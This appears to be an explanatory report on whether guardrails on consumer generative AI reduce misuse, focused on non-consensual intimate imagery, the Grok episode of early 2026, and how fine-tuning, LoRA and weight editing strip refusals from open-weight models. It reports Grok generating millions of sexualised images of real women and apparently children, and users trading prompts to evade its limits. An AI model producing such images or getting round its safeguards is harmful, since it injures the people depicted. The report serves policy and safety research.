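# How far guardrails on consumer generative AI reduce misuse, and how specialist providers avoid them

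## What guardrails are and who misuses generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video on request, and most companies that offer them to the public try to block some requests. Guardrails are the technical measures they use to do this. They include refusal, where a model is trained to decline certain requests, and separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's output. The misuse researchers have measured best is the creation of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent.

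If someone uploads an ordinary photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without the clothes, a consumer service will usually decline. A consumer service is a general-purpose chatbot or image generator that its provider runs for the public. In January 2026, Reuters reporters tried a milder request, asking for sexualised or humiliating edits of clothed photographs of themselves and one another. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every time, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. A nudify tool is an app, site or bot that makes fake nude or sexual images from photographs of real people. Given the colleague's photograph, it returns the result within minutes. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey of 181 such websites, reports that they usually offer one to five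 free images and then charge for more, sometimes as little as $1 each.

The technology behind the two answers may be much the same. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that nudify tools typically run on general-purpose image models that anyone can download, although Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that the apps do not disclose which model they use. The providers differ more clearly in what they build around the model and what they sell. A consumer service sells a general-purpose tool and treats requests to undress someone in a photo as a liability, whereas a nudify provider sells those images.

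Large consumer services do not always refuse, however. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced the sexualised images in 45 of Reuters' first 55 attempts and in 29 of 43 later ones, often after the reporters had said the person pictured did not consent. Ding and colleagues also cite press reports of users who got ChatGPT and Gemini to change women's clothing to bikinis in images.

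### The layers of protection

The earliest layer is the choice of training data. A model acquires most of its core knowledge from the text or images on which its developer first trains it, so leaving out pornography, or papers on dangerous biology, gives it less of that material to reproduce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that this approach resists harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It can also leave the model without some useful abilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that leaving out whole fields of science gives durable protection, but that filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not.

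Refusal training comes next. The developer trains the model further, rewarding it for declining harmful requests until it does so habitually. This changes the model's behaviour far more than its abilities. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested ways to delete the ability itself, using harmless stand-ins such as factual recall. A successful method had to work after a developer discovered a dangerous skill, withstand hostile retraining and spare useful related skills. None of the methods tested met all three requirements.

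Safety filters are programs separate from the model that check a request before the model receives it or an answer before the user sees it; some inspect the model's internal activity in between. When a filter blocks something, the user gets a stock apology. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such filters, note that an attacker must then defeat both the filter and the model's own refusals at once. Filters also add delay, use computing power and block some harmless requests by mistake. Companies rely on the two defences to different degrees. When Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, put four chatbots through sustained attacks, a filter in Meta's product stopped most of them before the model could reply, whereas Anthropic's Claude resisted even through the developer connection, which has few added protections. Attacks succeeded in most attempts on Google's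 Gemini and in more than a third on the ChatGPT app.

The last layer is the account. People generally log in to consumer services, so the provider can search their records for patterns across many conversations and suspend accounts. How it responds to what it finds depends on its staff and policies. OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT conversations of a person who later killed eight people in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting of February 2026. According to Steel and colleagues, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some urged the company to tell the police, but its leaders judged that the case fell short of their threshold for doing so. OpenAI has since lowered that threshold.

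### What survives a download

All four layers can work together only while the developer runs the model. Many developers instead publish a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and determine what it produces. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on suitable hardware and alter it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefits of publishing weights: hospitals or firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, researchers can look inside the model, and small companies can compete without building one from scratch.

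It also moves control of the guardrails to whoever holds the copy.

| Layer | Where it sits | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | In the weights | Survives; someone who wants the missing ability has to teach it to the model |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Survives at first; further training can undo it |
| Safety filters | In software around the model | Whoever runs the copy can switch them off |
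| Account monitoring and bans | With the provider | Gone, since the developer no longer sees who uses the model or for what |

The further training in the second row is called fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Most fine-tuning has an innocent purpose, such as teaching a model medical vocabulary for a clinic or capturing a style for an illustrator. But it can also weaken a model's refusals. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed protections designed to resist fine-tuning.

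Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the cost of fine-tuning. One layer of a large model might be a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, 16 million in all, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every one. LoRA keeps that grid fixed and trains two thin grids, say 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, whose product is added to the original. The thin grids hold 64,000 numbers between them, 0.4 per cent of the full set, so the result is a small file that people can easily share. With image models, a handful of photographs can be enough to train a LoRA that reproduces a particular person's face, which is why the technique matters so much for NCII.

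Two image generators released in 2022 show how publishing a model's weights can affect misuse. In April OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which ran only on the company's servers. OpenAI had filtered sexual material out of the training data, and it screened requests and outputs, required registration and suspended suspicious users. In August Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual content. Its training data had been only weakly filtered, users could disable the content filter, and nobody could enforce the licence on a private computer. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of specific people at scale, while modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for it. The comparison cannot show how much of that gap came from open weights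 and how much from training data, because the two products differed in both.

A developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model after publishing it. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

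### From developer to user

An open-weight model usually passes through several parties before it reaches someone who wants to misuse it. The developer publishes it on a model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face, where people post and download models and their adaptations. A modifier fine-tunes it or makes a LoRA for it, and often uploads the new version to the same platform, where another modifier may build on it. An app operator then puts a suitable version behind a simple page with an upload button, so the user needs no technical knowledge. Kamachee and colleagues describe the developers and platforms as the bottlenecks of this chain, because a small number of them supply many apps and users. Skilled users can skip the app and run a downloaded model on their own computers.

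A specialist provider is a business or group that adapts or repackages models to supply what consumer services refuse. Nudify tools are the most visible kind, but Casper and colleagues also point to text models that people have fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and to thousands more fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. The category's boundary is unclear, because articles that recommend "undressing" tools also list ordinary photo editors and face-swap apps whose makers never intended that use but did little to prevent it. Some apps send each request to a closed model through its developer's paid API instead of running a downloaded model, so the developer can still cut them off.

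Whichever route they take, specialist providers depend on other firms to bring them visitors, keep their sites running and collect their money. Ding and colleagues map eleven kinds of technology involved in NCII, including search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, hosting services and payment companies. Most become involved at the app stage, after the model has been passed on. Search engines supplied a quarter of the visits to the ten busiest nudify sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey. Many sites display familiar card logos, but on those the researchers examined closely, card payments ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The researchers found no sign that the mainstream card and payment companies knew what they were helping to sell. Regulators have begun to look at these firms as well. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported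 that the European Commission was questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users.

### Casual users and determined actors

How much guardrails protect people depends on who is trying to misuse the tool. A casual user would misuse a tool that is at hand but would not spend much effort or money to find another. A determined actor will pay, learn new skills or switch tools to get a result that was refused. Many people fall between these extremes, with some of the resources they need but not others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), which covers weapons and cyberattacks, separates these resources into technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A criminal gang may have money and time but no programmer. A teenager with a grudge against a classmate may have none of the six, and minors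 make up a large share of those who create non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

Specialist providers complicate the distinction because they sell the skill that a casual user lacks. Online communities can have a similar effect. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found people on the message board 4chan posting photographs of women and asking strangers to "nudify" them, and other members doing it for praise. Someone who would never learn to run a model can still get its output for a dollar or a favour. Whether a person counts as casual therefore depends partly on how cheap and easy it is to turn to another tool.

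For the same reason, a guardrail's block rate, the share of harmful requests it stops in a test, is by itself a poor measure of total harm. If 1,000 people each try once to misuse a service, its guardrails stop 900 of them, and 300 of those 900 then get what they wanted elsewhere, misuse falls by 60 per cent, although the block rate is 90 per cent. In general the fall is *b* × (1 − *d*), where *b* is the block rate and *d* is displacement, the share of blocked misuse that moves to another tool or provider. This formula leaves out people who rephrase and try again and people who never ask because they expect a refusal. It also counts all misuse equally, although one successful fraud may do more damage than a hundred crude jokes.

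*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out a fuller method. Testers measure how much time a person would need to get past the safeguards. The developer combines that with an estimate of how much time would-be misusers are willing to spend, works out the remaining risk, and subtracts the risk that existed before the product did. The result is the risk the model adds, which Zhang and others call marginal risk. Developers can measure the time needed to get past the safeguards in a laboratory. It is much harder to observe how much time misusers are willing to spend, or to measure the baseline risk, which shifts whenever another provider releases a better model or lowers its price.

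### Five views and four questions

People who accept most of this description still disagree about what to do. Some think guardrails on popular services prevent most misuse, because most people who would try it are casual users who stop when a service refuses. Others answer that retrained models make those guardrails easy to avoid, so refusals mainly send users to specialist providers. Many safety researchers would put safeguards in the model itself and on the platforms that share it. Advocates of market regulation focus on deployment incentives, the commercial or legal reasons for releasing a feature with more or fewer safeguards. They argue that companies will keep neglecting guardrails as long as doing so is profitable. Defenders of open development want the law to punish people who misuse AI without restricting the tools.

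Their disagreement is largely about four questions of fact. How reliably do guardrails stop harmful requests? Can anyone detect misuse when a person divides the work among several tools, each of which receives only a harmless piece? How much misuse moves elsewhere when one route closes? And can the law be enforced against providers that operate across several countries? One of the busiest nudify sites, for example, has company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law.

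## The view that guardrails on popular services prevent most misuse

Defenders of guardrails do not have to show that refusals and filters are impossible to avoid. Their case depends on who the would-be misusers are and how much trouble they will take:

1. Most people who would misuse generative AI are casual users.
2. Popular services put the technology in front of far more of these people than specialist providers do.
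3. A small obstacle, such as a refusal, a fee or the need to find another tool, makes most casual users give up.
4. Guardrails on popular services therefore prevent a great deal of harm, even though determined actors can get around them.

In the formula *b* × (1 − *d*), this means that displacement, *d*, is low. If most misusers are casual users, guardrails can stop most of the people who misuse the services. They can stop most of the misuse only if casual users also produce most of the harmful output, and a few persistent people can produce a great deal of it.

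Small obstacles matter because misuse usually takes several steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four that someone making a fake sexual image of a real person used to go through: find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the image in private, and publish it somewhere else. Each step takes some effort, and a person may give up at any of them.

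For a few weeks around New Year 2026, Grok reduced all four to a single public reply. The chatbot and the photographs were already on X, Elon Musk's social network, and the finished image appeared in the same conversation. Outside researchers were counting while the usual obstacles disappeared and then partly returned, so the episode is a useful, though uncontrolled, test of the argument.

### How the Grok episode unfolded

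The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), describe three ways to use Grok. People can tag the public @Grok account in a conversation on X, and anyone who can see the conversation can see the answer. X also has a private Grok chatbot. The third way is a separate app and website, where images stay private unless the user shares a link.

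xAI gave the public account the ability to make images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. In July it switched to a model that better preserved the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button took users to the Grok website, and they could post the result back to X.

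The companies told the Commissioner that they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images, and that they began investigating the same day. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson, reported that interest surged after that. Users asked Grok's account to undress women and children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly.

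On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited image generation through the public account to paying subscribers. xAI told the Commissioner that it also began blocking undressing requests to that account on 8 January. It said it extended the blocks to the private chatbot and the separate app and website on 14 January. X announced that no one could use the public account to make images of real people in revealing clothing any longer. But a week later, Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

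xAI and outside researchers disagree about how much effort the misuse took. xAI blamed "adversarial users" who got around its safeguards with innocent-sounding words. The non-profit research group AI Forensics found in *Grok Unleashed Updated* that simple, direct requests were enough. Casual users will readily type a plain request but will rarely work out how to disguise one. Both accounts may be partly right, because users can copy wording that someone else has found to work. Virginia's attorney general alleges that people openly traded requests that got past Grok's limits (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

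### How many images Grok made

Conger and colleagues counted images using posts that an analytics company had collected from X. The public account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. Those previous nine days included the first week of the new button, and the account had been able to edit photographs since the spring, so neither the ability nor the button produced the increase by itself. The increase came after Musk's post and the attention that followed.

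Conger and colleagues, the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh each counted how many of the images were sexual. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the Center's count, and TechSpot reported Oh's.

| Count | Period | What they examined | Sexualised images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
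| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images, sorted by two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 1.8 million, of women only (41% of posts) | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, sorted with the help of AI | About 3 million, of women, men and children (65%) | About 11,400 |
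| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Images posted by the public account | Those judged sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | About 6,700 |

The gap between 41 and 65 per cent comes mostly from what each team counted. The Center included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. Sampling error explains little of the gap, because a random sample of 20,000 estimates a share of this size to within one percentage point. It has a larger effect on estimates for the rarest images. The Center found 101 images that appeared to show children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

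None of these figures is a count of non-consensual images. The Center did not examine the requests, so its 3 million include pictures that Grok generated from written descriptions alone, and presumably some that people requested of themselves. Automated sorting can also inflate a count. Fontana and colleagues later used an AI model to find conversations in which Grok had produced a requested sexual image of a real person. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, of which a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. If the Times analysis overcounted by the same proportion, the corrected count would still be about a million sexualised images of women in nine days.

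Oh also looked at the other leading websites for such images, which together averaged 79 an hour. Grok's rate was about 85 times that, but the comparison almost certainly leaves out most of what nudify tools make, because they normally deliver images to customers in private. The other sites' rate amounts to some 57,000 images a month, while the ten busiest nudify sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey received 161 million visits between December and February, or about 54 million a month. Oh's comparison is therefore good evidence that Grok dominated the images in public view, but weak evidence of how many images people make in total.

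### What changed after the restrictions

AI Forensics measured the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire, both before and after X acted. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed 20,000 images that Grok's public account made between 25 December and 1 January. People wore minimal attire in 53 per cent of them, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. The total number of images was also falling, so the number showing people in minimal attire fell more steeply than the share.

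X announced its ban on revealing edits only on 14 January, too late to explain much of this, so the earlier steps are more likely causes. Verified accounts made 22 per cent of the images before the limit to paying users and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit would have cut output by 78 per cent if those users had carried on as before and nobody had subscribed to get around it. A fee would not necessarily change what the remaining images showed, so the lower share in minimal attire suggests that the blocks xAI says it introduced on 8 January had some effect, or that users had begun asking for other things.

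Grok's app and website remained more permissive than its public account on X. AI Forensics and WIRED found that they would produce far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. Reuters also ran the tests described earlier, in which the chatbot usually complied, after X announced its new curbs. By then the public account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it could not reliably count harmful deepfakes on its app and website, so the fall on X does not show a fall across all of Grok.

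Requests also continued. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November and 1 April. Most dated from the end of December to 11 January, but people posted over 33,000 in February and over 15,000 in March. The search must have missed many requests, since its five-month total is well below the nine-day count of sexualised images. Still, the decline is consistent with people asking less once their requests stopped working.

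Fontana and colleagues examined Grok's images and found that it was still producing sexual images of real people on request, although the Institute thought it had apparently stopped complying. They sampled about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analysed roughly 50,000 in which it had made an image. In 3.05 per cent of these, a user had asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had produced one. The figure is 2.94 per cent without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share passed 6 per cent.

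This 3 per cent cannot be compared with January's 41 or 65 per cent to measure how far misuse fell. Fontana and colleagues counted only requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled, a much narrower category than "sexualised", and they had no comparable sample from before the restrictions. Their cases do suggest that Grok's blocks were narrow. Some kind of sexualised outfit featured in 54 per cent of them, but requests specifically for swimwear, which X had named in its ban, featured in only 5 per cent. Similarly, Conger and colleagues noticed in January that the public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards.

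Tests later in the year had mixed results. In June, WIRED reporters looked through hundreds of public links to the Grok website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused the reporters' prompts, while Google's Gemini refused one and fulfilled another. Researchers also told WIRED that Grok's newer filters seemed to have reduced undressing images of real people, and such images had become noticeably rarer on X. The other chatbots' refusals show that stronger guardrails were feasible. The Privacy Commissioner similarly concluded that robust safeguards before launch could likely have prevented the harmful images while still leaving users an editing tool.

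X has given little evidence of improvement. It told the Commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give the original number. xAI supplied no figures for its app and website. In June the Commissioner ruled that the companies had broken Canadian privacy law and had not demonstrated that their safeguards worked. The companies disputed the findings and said they were taking all reasonable steps, but they promised quarterly reports with statistics. xAI also said it had since improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and had barred non-paying users from the main image tool in its app.

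Removing images after publication was a poor substitute for stopping them beforehand. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X. Even after X deleted a post, the image remained available at its direct URL. In late March the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find sexualised images that Grok had made in December. X told the Canadian investigators that, by 6 March, it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery because of reports from users in Canada.

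Most official inquiries have yet to produce a finding. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened one on 12 January and by 14 October had narrowed it to X's duties over illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the European Commission had not decided its own case by early December, and that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports under the act. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November. Virginia says in its complaint that limiting the tool to subscribers did not stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable". xAI replied that it had promptly tightened its protections and that the people who make such images should face prosecution. In July it had sued a user, a South Carolina man, over child abuse images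 allegedly made with Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

### Casual users, publicity and reach

Fontana and colleagues also counted how often each person appeared in their confirmed cases, which roughly tests the claim that most misusers are casual. Among 19,998 people who asked Grok for an image, 839 obtained at least one sexual image of the kind the researchers were looking for. Four-fifths of the 839 appeared only once. The other 170 accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and nine of them accounted for 20 per cent.

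A guardrail that deterred everyone who appeared once, but nobody who appeared more often, would have stopped 80 per cent of the misusers but only 44 per cent of the misuse, which is a large share but not a majority.

The calculation could be wrong in either direction. The researchers saw only a sample of conversations, so some people who appeared once had probably made other images, which would make the true share of one-time users lower. But X had already put the public account's image tool behind a subscription before the study began, which would have driven away many casual users. They may have made up a much larger share of users in early January, before that restriction.

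Repeated use also does not make someone a determined actor. A person may make twenty images because each takes ten seconds and still give up at the first refusal. The argument depends on what people do when the tool stops working, which frequency of use does not measure. The concentration of cases in a few accounts suggests that early suspensions would be an easy supplement to refusals and filters. Suspending the nine busiest accounts early could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases, provided their owners did not open new ones.

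Publicity is a more serious difficulty, because it could explain both the rise and the fall. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 3,307 posts carrying news about AI-made intimate images in December and 18,510 in January. Many users probably learned from Musk's post, the news or other people's replies that Grok would make such images, and some joined in because everyone else seemed to be doing it. Requests would have fallen as attention faded, even without new guardrails. A cleaner test would need a guardrail to change while publicity stayed the same, but in January both changed at the same time.

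The period before the surge offers a partial comparison, because the public account was then posting only about 35,000 images a day of all kinds. This low volume supports the idea that casual users act on what is easy and in front of them, but it also means that guardrails cannot account for all of the later decline.

The claim about reach also needs qualifying. The 181 nudify sites in the Institute's survey had about 40 million visitors a month, though people who used several sites may be counted more than once. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in the last quarter of 2025, only about twice as many. Grok could reach many more people through X, which had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada in April 2025, while xAI reported 1.3 million there for February 2026.

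People generally visit nudify sites for what they sell, and more than half the visits to the ten busiest came directly, without a search engine or a link from another site. Most people open X for other reasons. A guardrail on X can stop someone who has never looked for a nudify tool but has seen a stranger's photograph and other users' replies to it. It does far less to stop the millions who already know where to find one, and the figures from X do not show how many blocked users went to nudify sites instead.

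Even if many did, the harm would not be quite the same. Some of the users whose posts the Institute studied wanted to humiliate a woman publicly and make sure she knew. Grok's public account did this for them by posting the altered picture in a reply beneath her photograph. A nudify tool gives its customer a file, and anyone who wants the woman and her followers to see it then has to post it from an account that X can suspend.

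## The view that retrained models make those guardrails easy to avoid

A refusal on ChatGPT binds only the people who are using ChatGPT. Critics of relying on guardrails start from that limit and argue as follows:

1. Anyone can download open-weight models that are capable enough for much of the misuse people attempt.
2. Retraining can remove such a model's refusals, or teach it something its developer left out, at little cost.
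3. One person's work can serve many others, because a model file costs almost nothing to copy and an app can put it behind an upload button.
4. A guardrail on one service therefore does not bind a determined actor, and specialist providers bring the same freedom to casual users.

In the formula *b* × (1 − *d*), critics expect displacement, *d*, to be high.

The conclusion covers both determined actors and casual users, and the two claims need different evidence. For determined actors, it is enough that suitable models exist and that retraining works. Casual users will not retrain anything, so the claim about them also requires a market of ready-made tools that they can find, afford and use. Even a large market would not prove that people turn to these tools after a popular service refuses them. Researchers have measured the supply of retrained models and ready-made tools much better than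 they have measured whether users switch to them.

### Why retraining weakens refusals

Refusals are fragile partly because models learn them late. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, explain that a text model first acquires its knowledge without guardrails, then learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. Later fine-tuning changes the same weights, and unless the new examples include refusals, little preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

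Companies rarely publish the details of their safety training, so the researchers built their own guardrail. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had no safety training to follow instructions, and included about 7,700 examples of safe responses to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned copies of this model on other material and measured how often harmful test requests succeeded.

| Training the model received | Harmful requests that succeeded |
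|---|---|
| Instructions only, no safety examples | 63% |
| Instructions and safety examples | 3% |
| The same, then 16,000 chat conversations with summaries | 30% |
| The same, then 52,000 everyday instructions with answers | 32% |
| The same, then 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 64% |

Retraining on a hundred harmful examples made the model as unsafe as it would have been without safety training. Retraining on harmless chat summaries and everyday instructions still removed nearly half of the protection.

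Hsiung and colleagues traced part of this damage to similarities between the old and new training data. The guardrail did five percentage points worse when the safety examples resembled the everyday instructions than when they did not. The gap grew to ten points when the researchers also mixed some safety examples into the new training. But when they retrained the model on only the 100 harmful examples, the choice of safety data made no consistent difference. Choosing that data carefully might therefore protect a clinic that retrains a model innocently, but it would hardly hinder someone trying to remove the refusals. The researchers used small models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

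Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, looked more closely at accidental damage. They fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary collections of questions and answers, after excluding anything related to safety. They repeated each run five times with different random settings, then gave every model 440 unsafe requests. With each combination of model and data, the retrained models fulfilled substantially more requests on average than the originals did. But the size of the increase varied. The same model, trained in the same way on the same data, fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of the requests.

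The team also retrained one model on its own answers to the same questions. This model was far less harmful than the copies trained on other people's answers, so the new content, rather than retraining itself, appears to cause most of the increase in harm. Fraser and colleagues conclude that most well-intentioned developers probably do not know that they are releasing a less safe model. A specialist provider may therefore find models whose refusals were weakened unintentionally.

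Deliberate retraining removes guardrails more thoroughly. Fraser and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which it cut Llama 2 chat models' refusals of unsafe instructions from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent. Another team removed GPT-4's guardrails by retraining it on 340 examples, although OpenAI has never published that model's weights. Companies that let customers fine-tune a closed model therefore face the same weakness, but they can screen the training data and close the customer's account. Some people instead edit a downloaded model's weights directly so that it can no longer refuse, which costs even less than retraining.

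Image models differ because many open-weight ones have no refusals to remove. Retraining them mostly adds knowledge, such as a particular person's face or a kind of sexual scene. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a survey of image models tailored for harmful services, compared 170 adapted models with the 18 originals they were made from and scored the harmfulness of their images from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 3.07, while the adapted models averaged 3.49 on the kind of content they were tailored to produce. The gain is modest because the originals already produced much of what the researchers requested. The test used only two requests for each kind of harm, and it measured general content rather than how well a model could reproduce a chosen person, which is often what matters most for NCII.

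### How many adapted models are in circulation

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models adapted to depict real people. On one large platform for image models, they found 34,439 that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which were downloaded 14.9 million times in total between November 2022 and December 2024. Four-fifths were LoRAs. Many creators reported using as few as 20 photographs, and one video tutorial advertised results in 15 minutes on a home computer. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux, a new open-weight image model, came out, and by December people were adding almost 2,400 a month.

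The "Celebrity" tag was misleading, since more than a thousand of the models also carried a tag for Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. The team examined about 2,000 such models on two platforms by hand and found that 96 per cent depicted women.

A few accounts supplied many of the models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, about half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Each model had about 430 downloads on average. This fits the premise that one person's work can serve many others, but download counts don't measure use, since one user may make thousands of images with a file and another may never open it.

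Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models, but that figure is not a count of models for making sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of them as "sexy" and fewer than 1 per cent as "nude" or "nsfw". The platform prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave creators a good reason to leave out such tags, and a model that only reproduces a face can still help someone make NCII. The share intended for making NCII is therefore probably well above the share with an explicit tag, but it can't be determined from the tags.

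Wang and colleagues searched more platforms for a wider range of harms. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 image models on eight platforms, all openly advertised by their makers for uses that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts. Three-quarters were for sexual or nude content. The total counts each version of a model and each copy on another site separately. It also covers more than abusive deepfakes, since 38 per cent of the entries involved possible infringement of intellectual property, such as unlicensed cartoon characters.

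Of the models, 935 advertised the likeness of a real person, far fewer than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found on a single platform. The difference probably comes mostly from the search method. Wang and colleagues searched for terms taken from the platforms' rules, and such a search could easily miss a model whose title is just an actress's name.

Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models came with the standard safety filter, and the makers of eight of those included instructions for switching it off. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 1,102 software projects used the adapted models. Most were general tools for running or training image models, and the researchers judged that 15 were designed for harmful services.

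People who cannot retrain a model themselves can evidently pay someone else to do it. Wang and colleagues linked 668 of the models, on three platforms, to one operation that took paid requests through an online form and displayed 914 completed commissions. It dealt mainly in pornography and fictional characters.

### Models that outlast their removal

A platform can delete an adapted model, but not copies stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found 8,318 of the models in their study through an archive site that tracks these copies. The original platform had already removed 997 of them, or 12 per cent, but people could still download them through the archive.

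In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) found a much higher share among models shared on 4chan. Users there had posted or pointed to 4,216 working links to adapted models, and publishers described 1,451 of those models as sexually explicit. Nearly all the explicit models were available through a single archive, and 63 per cent of these had disappeared from their original platform at least once.

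The figures of 12 and 63 per cent do not necessarily contradict each other. Wang and colleagues counted bans across many kinds of model, including those that merely copy a cartoon style. Cui and colleagues looked only at explicit models, which platforms are more likely to remove, and counted any deletion, even if the model later returned. People may also be more willing to share an archive link when the original no longer works. Both results support the critics' claim that a model is hard to withdraw once it has been public.

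### How people on 4chan use the models

Download counts are a poor measure of abuse, so Cui and colleagues also examined the images and videos themselves. For 41 days in early 2026, they followed a 4chan board where people request fake sexual images. They identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people, about a third of them videos. Detection software attributed 42 per cent of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family of models and 67 per cent of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video generator. Wan's developers reported filtering inappropriate material out of its training data, but users can fine-tune the model on such material.

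The board works because a few skilled people serve many who lack the skill. The most prolific member produced 780 of the items. Others advertised a menu of effects and asked people to submit photographs. Links to Grok and other consumer services also appeared, but the researchers found few cases of someone getting past the restrictions on a general-purpose service. Critics can point to the board as a place where guardrails on popular products barely matter. Defenders could reply that it attracts people who have already decided to look for such images. The study cannot show how many of them first tried a consumer service and gave up.

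It also changes what the counts of adapted models mean. About 56 per cent of the items depicted people who were not celebrities, although the software that classified them was right in only 88 of 100 test cases. Most of the explicit models on offer reproduced a particular person, almost always a famous woman. A user who wants to humiliate a classmate will not find a ready-made model of her, but no longer needs one, because newer tools can work from a single photograph. The number of adapted models is therefore a poor measure of the risk to private individuals, since one general tool can be used against anyone.

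### Uncensored text models

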